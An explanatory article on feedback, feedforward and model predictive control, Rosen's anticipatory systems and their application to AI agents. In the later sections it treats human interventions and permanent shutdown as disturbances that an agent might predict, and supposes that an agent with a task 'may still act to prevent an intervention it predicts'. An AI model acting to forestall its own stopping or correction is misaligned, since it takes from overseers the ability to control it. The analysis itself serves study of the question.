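# Feedback, Feedforward and Anticipatory Systems: When AI Agents Act on Predicted Disturbances

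## What is the difference between feedback and feedforward control?

Feedback and feedforward are the two basic methods control engineers use to keep a system behaving as desired despite outside disturbances. A feedback controller measures the result and corrects a deviation after it appears. A feedforward controller measures the disturbance and acts early enough that, ideally, no deviation appears. Heating systems, chemical plants and animal bodies rely on both. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen based his theory of anticipatory systems, which contain models of their own future, on feedforward. The distinction also applies to AI agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions to reach a goal. An agent may deal with an obstacle once it is in the way, or act earlier because it predicts one.

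### The parts of a control loop

A heated room illustrates the basic terms of control. The room is the controlled system, or plant. Its air temperature is the controlled variable, and the temperature the occupants want, say 20 degrees, is the set point, or reference. The thermostat is the controller, and the radiator it operates is the actuator. A disturbance is any influence other than the controller's own action that pushes the temperature away from the set point, such as an open window, a cold night or a roomful of guests. The error is the set point minus the measured temperature, so a reading of 19 degrees means an error of 1 degree.

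Suppose someone opens the window. The air cools, and the thermometer reading drops to 19.8. The controller subtracts this from 20, finds an error of 0.2 degrees and turns up the radiator. The room warms a little, the next reading gives a smaller error, and the controller reduces the heat. This is a closed loop because each action changes the measurement that the next action depends on.

The thermostat does not identify the window as the cause, and would respond in the same way to a draught from the hall or a cold wall. *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of course slides on chemical process control, lists among the main advantages of feedback that it corrects a deviation whatever the source, and that it requires little knowledge of the process and no mathematical model. The drawback is that the thermostat does not act until the temperature has changed.

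A feedforward system could use a contact switch on the window frame. When the window opens, the switch sends a signal to the controller, which uses a model of how much an open window cools the room and how much a given amount of heat warms it. The controller then turns up the radiator enough to offset the predicted cooling, without using the thermometer reading. Feedforward control needs a sensor for the disturbance and at least a rough model, and here it leaves the draught from the hall uncorrected because no sensor detects it.

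A thick wall also reduces the effect of cold weather, without measuring anything. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (2001), by F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn, lists such passive buffering as a third mechanism of regulation. A wall can only dampen fluctuations, so it cannot hold a room above the average temperature outside.

### The window in numbers

Suppose each extra kilowatt from the radiator eventually warms the room by 2 degrees, and an open window eventually cools it by 5 if the heating doesn't respond. The thermostat uses proportional feedback, the simplest kind, which adds heat in proportion to the error, here 4.5 kilowatts per degree. One degree of error then adds enough heat to warm the room by 9 degrees, so the loop gain is 9.

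When the temperature has settled, the remaining error *e* must equal the window's 5 degrees of cooling less the 9*e* degrees of heating:

e = 5 − 9e, and therefore e = 5 / (1 + 9) = 0.5

The room ends up half a degree too cold. The radiator is giving an extra 2.25 kilowatts, which offsets 4.5 of the 5 degrees. The last half degree remains because a proportional controller supplies extra heat only while there is an error. With no error, the extra heat would stop and the room would cool again. A higher gain shrinks the error but never eliminates it. For example, a loop gain of 99 leaves an error of 0.05 degrees.

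The feedforward controller divides 5 by 2 and adds 2.5 kilowatts as soon as the window opens. If its model is exact, the added power cancels the effect of the open window, and the error is 5 − 2 × 2.5 = 0.

Many feedback controllers add integral action to proportional control. Integral action keeps increasing the correction while an error persists, so it eventually removes the half-degree error, but it doesn't prevent the initial dip. Drivers can feel the same behavior with cruise control. *Overview of the Field*, a survey of control engineering, describes a car that slows at the start of a climb, gradually regains its speed through integral action, and slightly overshoots that speed at the top.

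### The ideal compensator

The calculation above ignores time. A room responds gradually, and it may respond faster to the window than to the radiator. Engineers describe this response with a transfer function, a formula for how strongly and how late an output follows an input. It applies to systems in which doubling the input doubles the output. For a steady input, it reduces to a single number, such as the 2 degrees per kilowatt above. For changing inputs, it contains a variable, *s*, that stands roughly for how fast the signals change. Engineers can analyse a chain of devices with ordinary algebra, multiplying the transfer functions for effects in sequence and adding those for effects side by side.

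Let D be the disturbance, U the control signal, and Y the deviation of the temperature from its set point. Let G be the transfer function from the disturbance to the temperature, and P the one from the control signal, through the actuator, to the temperature. The two effects add:

Y = G·D + P·U

A feedforward compensator F computes the control signal from the disturbance, so U = F·D. Substituting this gives Y = (G + P·F)·D. For Y to stay at zero whatever the disturbance does, the bracket must be zero, which requires

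F = −G / P

The ideal compensator is therefore F = −G/P, where G is the disturbance's transfer function and P is the actuator's. APMonitor's *Feedforward Control* states the same rule in words. In the room, G is −5 degrees per open window and P is 2 degrees per kilowatt, so F is 2.5 kilowatts per open window, as before.

Now add a feedback controller C, which contributes −C·Y to the control signal. The deviation becomes

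Y = (G + P·F)·D / (1 + P·C)

Feedforward subtracts one effect from another in the numerator of this fraction, while feedback makes the denominator large. *Feedforward Design*, a chapter of a textbook on the standard industrial feedback controller, notes that feedforward is more sensitive to error, because a modest mistake in either term leaves a remainder, but that it doesn't risk making the system unstable as feedback does. The slides in *Feedforward and Ratio Control* explain that stability depends on the denominator, which does not contain F. Engineers can therefore tune feedback and feedforward separately.

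The formula for F includes the inverse of the actuator's response, which is sometimes impossible to build. Suppose hot water takes ten minutes to reach the radiator, while cold air comes through the window at once. An exact compensator would have to start ten minutes before the window opens. In the algebra, dividing by P turns the delay into a negative delay, so F would need the future value of D. Engineers commonly drop the negative delay and make the compensator act more strongly at the start. Alternatively, they can forecast the disturbance.

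Feedforward helps most when a disturbance takes a long time to reach the controlled variable and the actuator can act on that variable quickly. *Feedforward Design* concludes that feedforward has no advantage over feedback if the disturbance shows up in the output at the same time as in the extra sensor.

### Three grades of control

Controllers differ, then, in how early they can act, and that depends on the evidence they act on.

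| Grade | What the action depends on | Why the radiator comes on |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | An error that exists now | The thermometer reads 19.5 degrees |
| Feedforward control | A disturbance, or a sign of one, that a sensor registers or someone announces | The window contact has opened |
| Forecast-based control | A disturbance that only a model predicts | It is 7:30, and the window usually opens at 8:00 |

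Building engineers make the same distinction. *Weather Forecast Control for Heating of Multi-Family Buildings*, by Olsson, Filipsson and Trüschel, compares forecast-based heating control with both feedback and feedforward control.

Forecast-based control is a stronger form of feedforward, and the border between them depends on what the signal is evidence of. A hand on the window latch is a sign of one particular opening, and a tenant who says "I'm going to air the room" announces it. At 7:30 the controller has neither signal, only a clock and a record of earlier mornings, so it wastes the heat if the tenant is away that day. A weather forecast reaches a building as a message, but it still belongs to the third grade, because a model predicted the cold and no instrument at the building has registered it. Some cases will be hard to place, such as dark clouds, which are both a sign of rain and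 a reason to predict it.

A controller can predict and still not belong to the third grade. As *Overview of the Field* points out, a good thermostat turns the heating off slightly before the room reaches the set point, because the heating and the sensor lag. It anticipates the effect of its own heating, but it responds to an open window only after the temperature falls.

### Model predictive control

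The standard engineering form of forecast-based control is model predictive control, or MPC. An MPC controller for the room would repeat the following cycle, perhaps every quarter of an hour:

1. It measures the current state of the room.
2. It takes in a forecast of the disturbances over a fixed period ahead, the horizon. For a building this might cover a day of outdoor temperatures, sunshine and occupancy.
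3. It uses a model of the room to compute how the temperature would develop under different heating plans, and selects the plan with the lowest cost that respects the radiator's limits.
4. It carries out the first step of that plan, discards the rest, and begins again with a new measurement.

In symbols, the controller chooses heating levels u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁ to minimise the sum, over the steps of the horizon, of

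(yₖ − r)² + λ·uₖ²

Here yₖ is the predicted temperature at step *k*, r is the set point, and λ is the weight given to heating relative to discomfort. The model makes its predictions with the rule xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ), which computes the room's next state from its present state x, the heating u and the forecast disturbance d.

The forecast matters most when the actuator is weak. Suppose the radiator has only 1.5 kilowatts in reserve. Once the window is open, even a feedforward controller with an exact model can offset only 3 of the 5 degrees. An MPC controller with a forecast of the eight o'clock opening can warm the room and its walls beforehand, say to 21 degrees. It deliberately creates a small error to avoid a larger one later. Neither a feedback controller nor a plain feedforward controller would do that, because at 7:30 there is no error and no open window to respond to.

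Drgoňa, Picard and Helsen (2020), who tested MPC in the field, write that it is superior to other strategies for large buildings in simulations and pilot studies, and that it can use forecasts of weather and occupancy. *Field demonstration of a scalable predictive energy management approach for multi-family buildings* reports a more recent trial, which ran through the 2024–2025 heating season in a renovated 20-apartment building in Neuchâtel, Switzerland. The controller scheduled the heat pumps and used heat stored in the building itself to lower electricity costs without loss of comfort.

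MPC can work without a forecast of disturbances. If the controller assumes that current conditions will continue, it still plans ahead, but only for the consequences of its own actions. MPC also uses feedback, because the controller recalculates its plan after each new measurement. The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* notes that a controller may apply several steps of its plan before it measures again, and that it runs without correction during those steps.

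### Why engineers use both

Model predictive control (MPC) combines feedforward and feedback in one calculation. Simpler installations run the two in parallel and add their outputs. Feedforward removes most of the effect of disturbances that sensors can detect. Feedback supplies what engineers call trim, correcting for an inaccurate model, measurement errors and undetected disturbances.

The water level in a steam boiler is a common example. Pipes can burn if the level falls too low, and water can enter and damage the turbine if it rises too high. When the turbine draws more steam, the pressure drops and extra bubbles form in the water, so the level rises at first even though the boiler is losing water. A controller that measured only the level would then cut the water supply when the boiler needs more. The design in *Feedforward Design* therefore compares the outgoing steam with the incoming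 water and quickly adjusts the water to match, while a feedback loop uses the measured level to correct any remaining error.

Principia Cybernetica Web makes the stronger claim that when feedforward is used alone, its errors accumulate and eventually destroy the system. This is literally true of a boiler. If the water supply falls short of the steam by one litre a minute, the shortfall grows every minute until something measures the level. In a room, a constant mistake in the heating produces only a constant temperature error, because heat leaks out faster as the room gets warmer. In both cases, only measuring the result can reveal the mistake.

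The same article explains why feedback is often enough. Most deviations grow slowly, so a controller can correct them while they are small. A sensitive thermostat, for example, can act when the room has cooled by a tenth of a degree. Feedback fails when the damage comes all at once, which is why someone who sees a gun pointing at them should move before the bullet arrives. The extreme case is a terminal disturbance, which ends the controller's operation and so leaves no controller to correct the error.

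### Where the distinction comes from

Gunnery made prediction a practical problem for control engineers. An anti-aircraft shell takes time to climb, so the gun has to point to where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to extrapolate an aircraft's path from tracking data. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces a founding essay of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to this work.

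*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies the behaviour of living and non-living objects by the relation between their inputs and outputs. It defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. It reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal governs what the object does next. This made purpose respectable in science, since purpose no longer required a cause that comes after its effect.

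They then divided feedback behaviour by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to and shows no sign of extrapolating its path. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be, which is a first-order prediction because it involves only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the path of the stone. This division does not match the three grades above, because Rosenblueth and colleagues treated prediction as a kind of feedback. The cat keeps watching the mouse and correcting its course. Their example of behaviour without feedback is a snake's strike at a frog, which is over before any signal from the eye could alter it.

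The word "feedforward" came from the literary scholar I. A. Richards, who used it in 1951 at one of the Macy conferences, where Wiener and other founders of cybernetics met. According to *Feedforward, I. A. Richards, Cybernetics and Marshall McLuhan* (Logan, 2015), Richards meant the context that a speaker supplies in advance so that listeners can understand what follows. The technique is older than the name, since engineers had used feedforward in electronic amplifiers even before the feedback amplifier existed.

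In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby based a general argument about the limits of feedback on the difference between reacting to a threat and reacting to the disaster itself. A mouse that reaches its hole before the cat strikes has reacted to the threat. A water bath with a thermostat cannot react to someone approaching with a cold flask, because it receives no information about the flask until the water cools.

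Ashby concluded from this that a regulator driven by error can never be perfect, because it receives information about disturbances only through their effect on the variable it is meant to hold constant. The better it holds that variable, the less information it receives. If it succeeded completely, the variable would never move, and the regulator would have no information on which to base the action keeping it still. The half degree in the heated room is a small example. Ashby's formal version assumes that the regulator's response depends only on the present outcome. A controller with integral action, which accumulates past errors, can therefore do better in the long run, but only after an error has occurred. Ashby still considered feedback useful where there are degrees of harm between normal and lethal, because small errors then carry the information that prevents large ones.

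Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, restated the contrast as one between error-controlled and cause-controlled regulation. Their example is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. A centre in its brain raises heat production if the blood cools, but a thermometer in the brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. They give no measurements for this. They also call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", which is true in principle, when the regulator can observe the cause and has an exact model. An engineer who lacks a sensor for the disturbance, or a good model, has reason to prefer error control.

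### The agent as a controller

The terms of control engineering correspond closely to those used for AI agents. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward), uses "agent", "environment" and "action" for what engineers call controller, controlled system and control signal. At each step the agent observes a state and selects an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward. Anything the agent cannot change at will counts as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors.

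Suppose an AI agent has to make a program pass all its tests, so it runs them, edits the code and runs them again. The set point is a full pass, the failing tests are the error, and a disturbance might be a colleague's change to a shared file or a server that goes down. If the agent restores its files after a crash, it is using feedback. If it saves its work because it has read that the server will restart at noon, it is using feedforward. If it has no notice of a restart but saves its work because servers of this kind tend to restart on Fridays, it is acting on a forecast. An intervention is a human act that stops, overrides, redirects or modifies the agent. It also comes from outside the agent, but it may change the set point instead of disturbing the work.

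The correspondence is loosest between reward and error. A controller can use the error to determine which way to correct and by how much, whereas a reward is only a score, and the agent seeks the largest total over time. Acting before any error appears can increase that total. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that earns 1 point for each empty can it collects but loses 3 points if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. When the charge is low, the robot can return to its base before the battery runs out. If it learns to do this through training, it is responding to a sign of trouble, as a feedforward controller does, although nobody has designed a compensator for it.

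A neural network is called "feedforward" if signals pass from one layer to the next and never loop back, whether or not it has anything to do with disturbances or prediction. A feedforward network that takes the room's temperature error as input and returns a radiator setting is a feedback controller.

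## What is an anticipatory system, and can a machine be one?

In 1985, Robert Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, which allows it to change its state now "in accord with the model's predictions" about a later moment. A heating controller that warms a room at 7:30 because its model predicts an open window at 8:00 seems to fit this definition. But some of Rosen's successors deny that today's AI systems are anticipatory, because they think anticipation requires more than the definition's wording suggests.

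### A prediction made in the present

Rosen's *Anticipatory Systems* (2012), the second edition of the 1985 book, starts from a conflict between biology and causality. Strictly defined, an anticipatory system's present changes would depend on future circumstances, which scientists rule out because a cause cannot come after its effect. Yet organisms often behave as if the future mattered. A tree, for example, drops its leaves as the days shorten, before the hard frosts arrive. Rosen replaced the future event with a prediction of it, which exists in the present and can act as an ordinary cause.

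Suppose that at 7:30 the heating controller runs a model of the next half hour, and that the calculation takes one second. The result is a number in the controller's memory, and that number turns on the radiator. The radiator comes on even if the tenant is away and the window stays shut, so the prediction causes the heating, not the opening of the window. Louie (2010), in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, likewise concludes that anticipatory systems do not violate causality.

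The model has to run faster than the events it predicts. If the controller needed forty minutes to predict the next thirty, its prediction would arrive after the window had opened. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling* (2026), describe this as a difference between the environment's nominal time and the model's surrogate time.

A pair of equations expresses the contrast. In a reactive system, the next state depends on the present state:

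x(t+1) = F(x(t))

In an anticipatory system, it also depends on a prediction, written here with a hat:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), x̂(t+1))

The system makes the prediction x̂(t+1) at time *t* from information it already has, so the second equation uses no information from the future.

In his preface, Rosen wrote that he was interested in any model-based behaviour, regardless of how the system acquired its model or whether the model was good. He expected to find such behaviour at every level of biology, from molecules upwards, and called it the essence of social and political activity. The second edition quotes an early reviewer, Minch, who contrasted reactive with anticipatory control much as engineers contrast feedback with feedforward.

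### The modelling relation

Rosen's theory depends on a precise account of how one thing can model another, which he called the modelling relation. Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, illustrate it with a ball in flight. Suppose the ball leaves the ground at 7 metres per second forwards and 3.5 metres per second upwards. Someone who wants to know where it will land can proceed in four steps:

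1. Encode: turn the ball's state into numbers, here the two speeds.
2. Infer: apply the laws of mechanics to the numbers. The flight lasts 2 × 3.5 / 9.8 = 0.71 seconds, and the ball travels 7 × 0.71 = 5 metres.
3. Decode: turn the answer back into a claim about the world, namely that the ball will land at that spot, at that moment.
4. Compare: watch where the ball actually lands.

The model is adequate if the calculation and the flight lead to the same place. In symbols, let *s* be the state of the ball, T the change that a period of flight makes to it, *e* the encoding, and *m* the corresponding step of the calculation. The requirement is

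e(T(s)) = m(e(s))

A calculation from measurements taken before the ball's flight must give the same numbers as measuring the ball afterwards. The calculation need not resemble the ball in any other way. It leaves out the ball's colour, its stitching and, in this simple version, the air. Every model omits something, and Rosen based his account of ageing and failure on those omissions.

### Model, object system and effectors

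Anticipation requires a forecast to change what the system does, so a person who only calculates where the ball will land is forecasting but not anticipating. Rosen's architecture therefore has three parts: the object system, whose behaviour matters; a model that predicts that behaviour; and effectors, which act under the control of the model's predictions.

In Soto-Astorga and Letelier's account of this architecture, the effectors can act directly on the object system, change the inputs it receives from its environment, or reset the model. Rosen's diagram is very close to an engineer's diagram of model predictive control. In a heated building, the object system is the room, the effector is the radiator, and the model is the program that computes tomorrow's temperatures. Resetting the model corresponds to the new measurement that begins each control cycle.

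Soto-Astorga and Letelier list four conditions for anticipation. An anticipatory system must contain a model of part of another system. The model's present state must encode a later state of that other system. The anticipatory system must act on the model's predictions through effectors. Finally, the model must help preserve some property of the anticipatory system, such as its organisation. This last condition is not in Rosen's one-sentence definition, and much of the dispute over whether machines can be anticipatory systems is about how to interpret it.

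### Forward activation

Rosen's biochemical example, forward activation, shows how simple a predictive model can be. In a simplified version, a cell converts substance A into B and then B into C. Each step has its own enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction. Suppose the cell works best when the amount of B stays constant. A sudden rise in A is then a disturbance, because it will soon produce extra B.

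Let the first enzyme convert A at the rate k₁A and the second convert B at the rate k₂B. The amount of B changes at the rate

dB/dt = k₁A − k₂B

and settles where the two terms are equal, at B = k₁A/k₂. With 10 units of A, k₁ = 1 per minute and k₂ = 2 per minute, B settles at 5 units. If A doubles to 20 and stays there, B climbs to 10.

A cell could limit the rise through feedback, with B stimulating the enzyme that removes it. That enzyme would then speed up only after B had begun to accumulate. In forward activation, A itself stimulates the second enzyme. If the enzyme's activity is proportional to A, so that k₂ = cA, the equation becomes

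dB/dt = A(k₁ − cB)

This is zero when B = k₁/c, whatever the amount of A. With c = 0.2, doubling A raises k₂ from 2 to 4. The second enzyme now removes the extra B as fast as the first produces it, so B stays at 5. Similarly, in the breakdown of sugar, fructose-1,6-bisphosphate stimulates pyruvate kinase, an enzyme several steps further along. In a longer chain like this, if the late enzyme speeds up long before the extra material reaches it, the amount of the intermediate substance falls at first.

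The amount of A serves as a prediction of the amount of B, though nothing in this pathway performs a calculation. Evolution has built the link between them into the enzyme's structure. The prediction can be false. If a poison blocks the first enzyme, A may rise while no new B forms, and the second enzyme uses up the remaining B faster than usual.

In engineering terms, forward activation is feedforward control, because A signals a disturbance that is already on its way. Rosen's category therefore includes more than forecast-based control. If the enzyme counts as anticipatory, a heater with a contact switch on the window probably should too.

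### When a prediction counts as a cause

A category this broad could include everything. An observer could describe even a stone rolling downhill as anticipating the valley floor, consistently with the equations. Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, excludes such cases by requiring a causal reading of Rosen's definition. The anticipatory equation must describe the system's behaviour, and its terms must also correspond to causes within the system.

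Soto-Astorga and Letelier make a similar distinction using a falling rock. The rock's present state determines its future states, but no part of the rock models the fall in advance and selects what the rock does next. By contrast, a false weather forecast would make the heating controller change the heating even if the room and the weather stayed the same. In the cell, a drug that bound to the second enzyme as A does would speed up that enzyme without any extra A. Both interventions change the action by altering only the prediction.

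Causation does not settle what the internal state is about. Chrisley imagines an animal with a nervous state that regularly occurs thirty seconds before a predator arrives. The state could mean "a predator will be here in thirty seconds" or "a predator is now thirty seconds away". Any supposed anticipation seems open to a similar reading about the present. Chrisley allows that the choice of reading may not matter, and it doesn't matter for control, since the animal flees at the same moment either way. He suggests that a state counts as an anticipation if the system uses it as one, for example to guide a hand to where a ball is about to arrive.

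Chrisley adds that any system that acts must also predict its own outputs, because they affect its later inputs. This applies to an AI agent predicting whether a person will stop it, because the person's decision may depend on what the agent does in the meantime.

### Weak and strong anticipation

Everything described so far relies on a model that is separate, at least in function, from the thing it predicts. The systems theorist Daniel Dubois called this weak anticipation. In strong anticipation, the系统's relation to future states comes from its own dynamics, without a model. The terms describe where the anticipation comes from, not how useful it is, so a controller with an excellent weather model is still weakly anticipatory.

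An equation can refer to a future state without containing a model. Take

x(t+1) = a·x(t)·(1 − x(t+1))

The next state appears on both sides of the equation, so it seems to help determine itself. Solving for it gives x(t+1) = a·x(t) / (1 + a·x(t)), which depends only on the current state. The system follows a rule that an observer can write in either form.

Stepp and Turvey argue that strong anticipation explains many abilities that psychologists usually attribute to internal models. Their first example is a baseball fielder running to catch a high ball. The fielder might predict the landing point by something like the four steps above and then run there. Another hypothesis is that the fielder runs so that the ball's image rises at a constant speed in the visual field. If the image accelerates upwards, the ball will land behind the fielder, who should move back. If it slows down, the fielder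 should move forwards.

The geometry explains why this works. Let *u* be the ball's forward speed, T the total time of flight and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. After *t* seconds the ball's height is (g/2)·t·(T − t), and its horizontal distance from the landing point is u·(T − t). For a fielder standing at the landing point, the ratio of height to distance is

(g/2)·t·(T − t) / (u·(T − t)) = g·t / (2u)

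The remaining flight time T − t cancels, so the ratio, which determines how high the ball appears, grows at a steady rate. A fielder who keeps it growing steadily will therefore meet the ball without knowing where or when it will land. This version ignores air resistance and the height of the fielder's eyes.

The fielder uses feedback to keep the acceleration of the image, the controlled variable, at its set point of zero. But the fielder also acts in advance of the catch, arriving before the ball does. A feedback loop can thus produce anticipatory behaviour if it controls a variable that carries information about a later event. Whether a system reacts or anticipates depends partly on which variable an observer considers.

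Stepp and Turvey use coupled lasers as an example from outside biology. A transmitter laser receives its own light back after a delay, which makes its intensity fluctuate chaotically. A receiver laser gets the transmitter's light almost at once. In an experiment by Sivaprakasam and colleagues, the receiver's fluctuations came before the matching fluctuations in the transmitter, even though the receiver had no influence on the transmitter. This happens because both lasers respond to the transmitter's light, which reaches the receiver before it returns to the transmitter.

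The effect also occurs when the delay is in the driven system. Let *x* be the driving system and *y* the driven one:

dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = f(y) + k·(x(t) − y(t − τ))

The last term adjusts *y* to reduce the difference between the present state of *x* and the state *y* was in τ seconds ago. If that difference reaches zero and stays there, the correction is zero and *y* is always in the state that *x* will reach τ seconds later, or y(t) = x(t + τ). The equations refer only to present and past states.

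Stepp and Turvey conclude that anticipation here belongs to the pair of systems and the way they are connected, and that neither system contains a model of the other. The weak point in this argument is the function *f*. When both systems follow the same law, the driven system is in effect a working copy of the driving one. Its states correspond to the driving system's states and could be used to predict them, which is what most people mean by an internal model. Stepp and Turvey partly answer this objection, since they also simulated a simple oscillator that ran ahead of a chaotic system with different and more complicated dynamics. But anticipation becomes less reliable when the two systems differ, and it fails if the delay is too long.

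Daily rhythms seem harder to explain without an internal model of the day. Human body temperature and the hormone cortisol begin to rise in the hours before waking, and daily cycles in many organisms continue for a time in constant light or darkness, when the environment no longer supplies the cycle. Stepp and Turvey use simulated coupled systems to argue that such features could also arise from synchronisation, without a predictive model. The simulations don't show which mechanism a particular organism uses.

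### The case that AI systems are reactive

Soto-Astorga and Letelier apply Rosen's distinction to current AI and classify it as clearly reactive, including large language models (the programs behind chatbots) and deep reinforcement learners (which use large neural networks to learn from reward). Their first reason is a formal one. The next state of such a program follows from its earlier states and a set of parameters, which matches their equation for a reactive system.

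That equation cannot separate machines from anticipatory systems. A system with a model computes its prediction from its present state, so x̂(t+1) = M(x(t)). Putting this into the anticipatory equation gives

x(t+1) = F(x(t), M(x(t)))

and the right-hand side depends only on x(t), as it does in a reactive system. Every anticipatory system that respects causality and includes its model in its state can be rewritten in this way. Stepp and Turvey make the same observation when they note that a predictive model also reacts to current conditions. The difference has to lie in the system's internal structure, in whether some part of it represents a later state and that part affects the action.

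Soto-Astorga and Letelier also argue from internal structure that AI systems contain no predictive models running on a faster timescale, only statistical summaries of their training data. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, and in their view these probabilities summarise past correlations without running ahead of anything. This is a good reason not to treat every "prediction" in machine learning as anticipation, since a program can predict the next word of a weather report without acting in response to the weather.

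However, the claim is false of AI in general. AlphaZero, a deep reinforcement learner that plays board games, searches through possible future positions before it moves, and its choice of move depends on them. Language models are a more open case, since an agent can describe the consequences of an action in text before taking it, and researchers have found evidence of planning inside some models.

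The objection to statistics would also apply to forward activation, which relies on a past correlation. Over evolutionary time, high levels of A regularly preceded high levels of B, and natural selection built that connection into an enzyme. Training can do something similar to a robot that learns to return to its base when its battery runs low. If the enzyme is anticipatory and the robot is not, the reason must be something other than how each acquired its response. Rosen's preface does leave out the techniques of extrapolation and correlation, but only because he was studying properties that do not depend on how a system obtained its model.

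Speed doesn't provide the reason either. Soto-Astorga and Letelier place an organism's model in its signalling and gene regulation. Signals inside cells take milliseconds to seconds and changes in gene activity take minutes, while the relevant conditions outside change over minutes to hours. But a fast process may only track the present, as a good thermometer does. If a model only has to be fast and correspond correctly to what it models, a computer that simulates a day of indoor temperatures in one second qualifies.

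They reply in a footnote that no computation can physically match the dynamics of an environment, because the same computation can run on many kinds of hardware. The modelling relation requires only that encoding, inference and decoding lead to the right answer, and a calculation of the ball's flight meets that requirement whether it is done on paper or on a computer.

### Self-production and computability

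The enzyme, unlike the robot, is part of a system that produces itself. Rosen called this property closure to efficient causation. In Aristotle's vocabulary, an efficient cause is whatever brings about a change, and in a cell the enzymes are the efficient causes. A cell's reactions produce the enzymes that drive them and replace those enzymes as they wear out, whereas a factory relies on other factories to make its machines. Rosen called his abstract models of such organisation (M,R)-systems, for metabolism and repair.

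Rosen and Louie also claimed that no computation can fully capture a system with this kind of closure. Roughly, an algorithm's operations must be specified before it can apply them, but in a closed organisation each operation depends on others that depend on it, with no starting point outside the loop. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026), a paper mainly about consciousness, treats this claim as proved. In its account of Louie's mathematics, closure is all or nothing, so adding parts to a machine can never bring it gradually closer to being alive.

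Soto-Astorga and Letelier defend a version of the result but acknowledge that others have contested it. Even if the theorem is correct, it applies to a class of abstract structures, and someone must still show that real cells belong to that class. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), who work in Rosen's tradition, make this point about closure diagrams in general. They argue that a diagram is a proposal about causal roles, and that only experiments can show whether a particular organism has them.

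The theorem would also do little to limit how a machine can behave. Bishop and Nasuto compare mechanistic descriptions of life to short straight lines that approximate a curve. The lines can fit as closely as anyone likes, although the curve never becomes straight. The remaining difference may be crucial to the nature of life, but a controller that has to predict when a window will open only needs a sufficiently close approximation.

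Following Louie, Bishop and Nasuto treat anticipatory systems as a wider class than living ones. An economy, a company's strategy or some kinds of AI network may qualify, because they use predictive models that outside agents build and maintain. Only a living system makes and repairs its own model. A footnote in the same paper places classical computers among reactive systems, alongside thermostats, which is hard to reconcile with this wider classification. The wider classification fits Rosen's published definition better.

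Other researchers in this tradition base their objection on agency. Johannes Jaeger, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), argued that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm works towards a target that someone else supplies. López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that present machines depend mostly on people for their goals and repair. They also argue that biological anticipation arises from the processes that maintain an organism, rather than from "a separately installed predictor". In their theory, these processes run at different speeds and constrain one another, so that the organism's present state favours future states in which it survives.

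They allow that a non-living system could be an agent if it regenerated its own organisation, had standards of success that arose from its own survival, and used anticipation to regulate its interactions with its environment. But they think nobody yet knows how to build such a system. Their position is more cautious than Soto-Astorga and Letelier's, and it makes the possibility of an artificial agent a question for experiment and engineering.

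### The sense an AI agent needs

The arguments about machines combine a claim about behaviour with a claim about life. A few systems show how far the two can come apart:

| System | Acts ahead of the event? | Has a predictive model? | Produces and repairs itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | No | No | No |
| Heater with a forecast and model predictive control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forward activation | Yes | Yes, in the enzyme's response to A | The whole cell does |
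| Coupled lasers | Yes | Disputed | No |

Under Stepp and Turvey's definition, the two lasers achieve strong anticipation, so a system can have it without being alive. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, however, identify strong anticipation with an organism's metabolism. We therefore cannot use Dubois's distinction to decide whether machines lack something that organisms have.

An agent that acts on a predicted disturbance needs anticipation in the behavioural sense and must also meet Chrisley's causal condition. Some internal state must carry information about a disturbance that has not yet affected the agent's task, and that state must affect what the agent does. For example, an agent that saves its work before an announced server restart anticipates in this sense if it would have kept working without saving if the notice had given a later time. The agent need not have made its own hardware, chosen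 its own task or cared about the result.

Self-production is relevant to why a system acts. Bishop and Nasuto point out that hunger matters to an animal because it needs food to survive. A program has no metabolism, so it may have no such stake in staying switched on. Its task can still give it a reason to avoid an interruption, because a stopped agent cannot finish the work. Similarly, a thermostat maintains its set point even though the room's occupants chose it. A machine with no goals of its own may therefore still act to prevent an intervention it predicts.

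The kind of anticipation also affects which disturbances an agent can handle. Coupled systems can anticipate the driving system only a short time ahead, and only while they keep receiving its signal. An agent can't synchronise with a terminal disturbance, such as a permanent shutdown, because it has never been through one before. The agent must either predict the shutdown with a model or already have a response learned in training from other runs, much as the enzyme's response to A came from evolution.

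## Does good control require a model of the disturbances?

Since 1970, theorists have published several proofs that a good enough controller must contain a model. Their definitions of "model" differ widely, however, and some of the models they describe would not help a controller foresee anything. This matters because if capable agents automatically had models of whatever might disturb them, they would also have models of the people who might stop them.

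### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby claimed in the title of their 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their mathematics concerns three random variables: the state of the system S, such as whether a window is open, the regulator's action R, and the outcome Z, which S and R together determine. The regulator observes S exactly, and its policy gives the probability P(R|S) of each action in each state.

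Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = Σ P(z) · log₂(1/P(z))

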